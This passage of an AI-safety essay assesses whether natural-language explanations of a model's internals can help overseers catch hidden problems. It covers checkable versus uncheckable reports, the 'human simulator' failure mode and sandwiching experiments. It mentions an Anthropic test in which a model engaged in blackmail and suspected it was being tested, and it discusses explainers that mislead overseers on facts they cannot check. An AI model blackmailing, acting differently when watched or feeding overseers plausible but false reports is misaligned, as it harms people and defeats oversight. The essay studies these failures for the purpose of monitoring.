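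The evidence favours using the descriptions in a supporting role. A description that prompts someone to look closer can be useful even if it is often wrong. Using the descriptions as a primary defence would mean treating the absence of a warning as reassurance, and that reassurance is weak. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus sometimes said openly that it suspected a test, yet the descriptions did not mention this suspicion, even at neighbouring tokens.

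### Reports that an overseer can check once told

An auditor might never think of the hidden word "moon", but once an explainer has named it, they can easily check it by asking the target for more hints and seeing whether those fit. They don't have to trust the explainer, and a false lead wastes only a little of their time. Similarly, the researchers used the descriptions of the faulty Russian training data to decide what to search for, and could then confirm the fault in the data itself. In the SmartVault, someone told that the diamond was gone could open the door and look.

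A report that nothing is wrong is harder to check than a report of a specific problem. If an explainer reports that the target knows of a security flaw in a particular line of code, a programmer can examine that line, but a report that the target knows of no flaws gives the programmer no particular place to look. A human simulator would report no flaws whenever the code had a flaw too subtle for people to find.

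Reports about motives and beliefs may be impossible to check even after someone has made them. Researchers can test predictions that follow from them, as Anthropic did with its more realistic prompts, but other internal states may lead to the same predictions. An explainer that has been right about hidden words may still be wrong about motives, since the human simulator would also have an excellent record on everything people can check.

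Researchers can study that step by making the overseer artificially ignorant. Mallen and colleagues relate their experiments to this approach, known as sandwiching, in which less knowledgeable people supervise a model and experts then grade the results. For explainers, the overseer could be a judge who sees only the text and rewards claims that the text confirms. The researchers would then test the explainer on randomly chosen facts they had planted in the target and hidden from the judge. A human simulator would do no better than chance on those facts, because it would give the answers the judge would have guessed.
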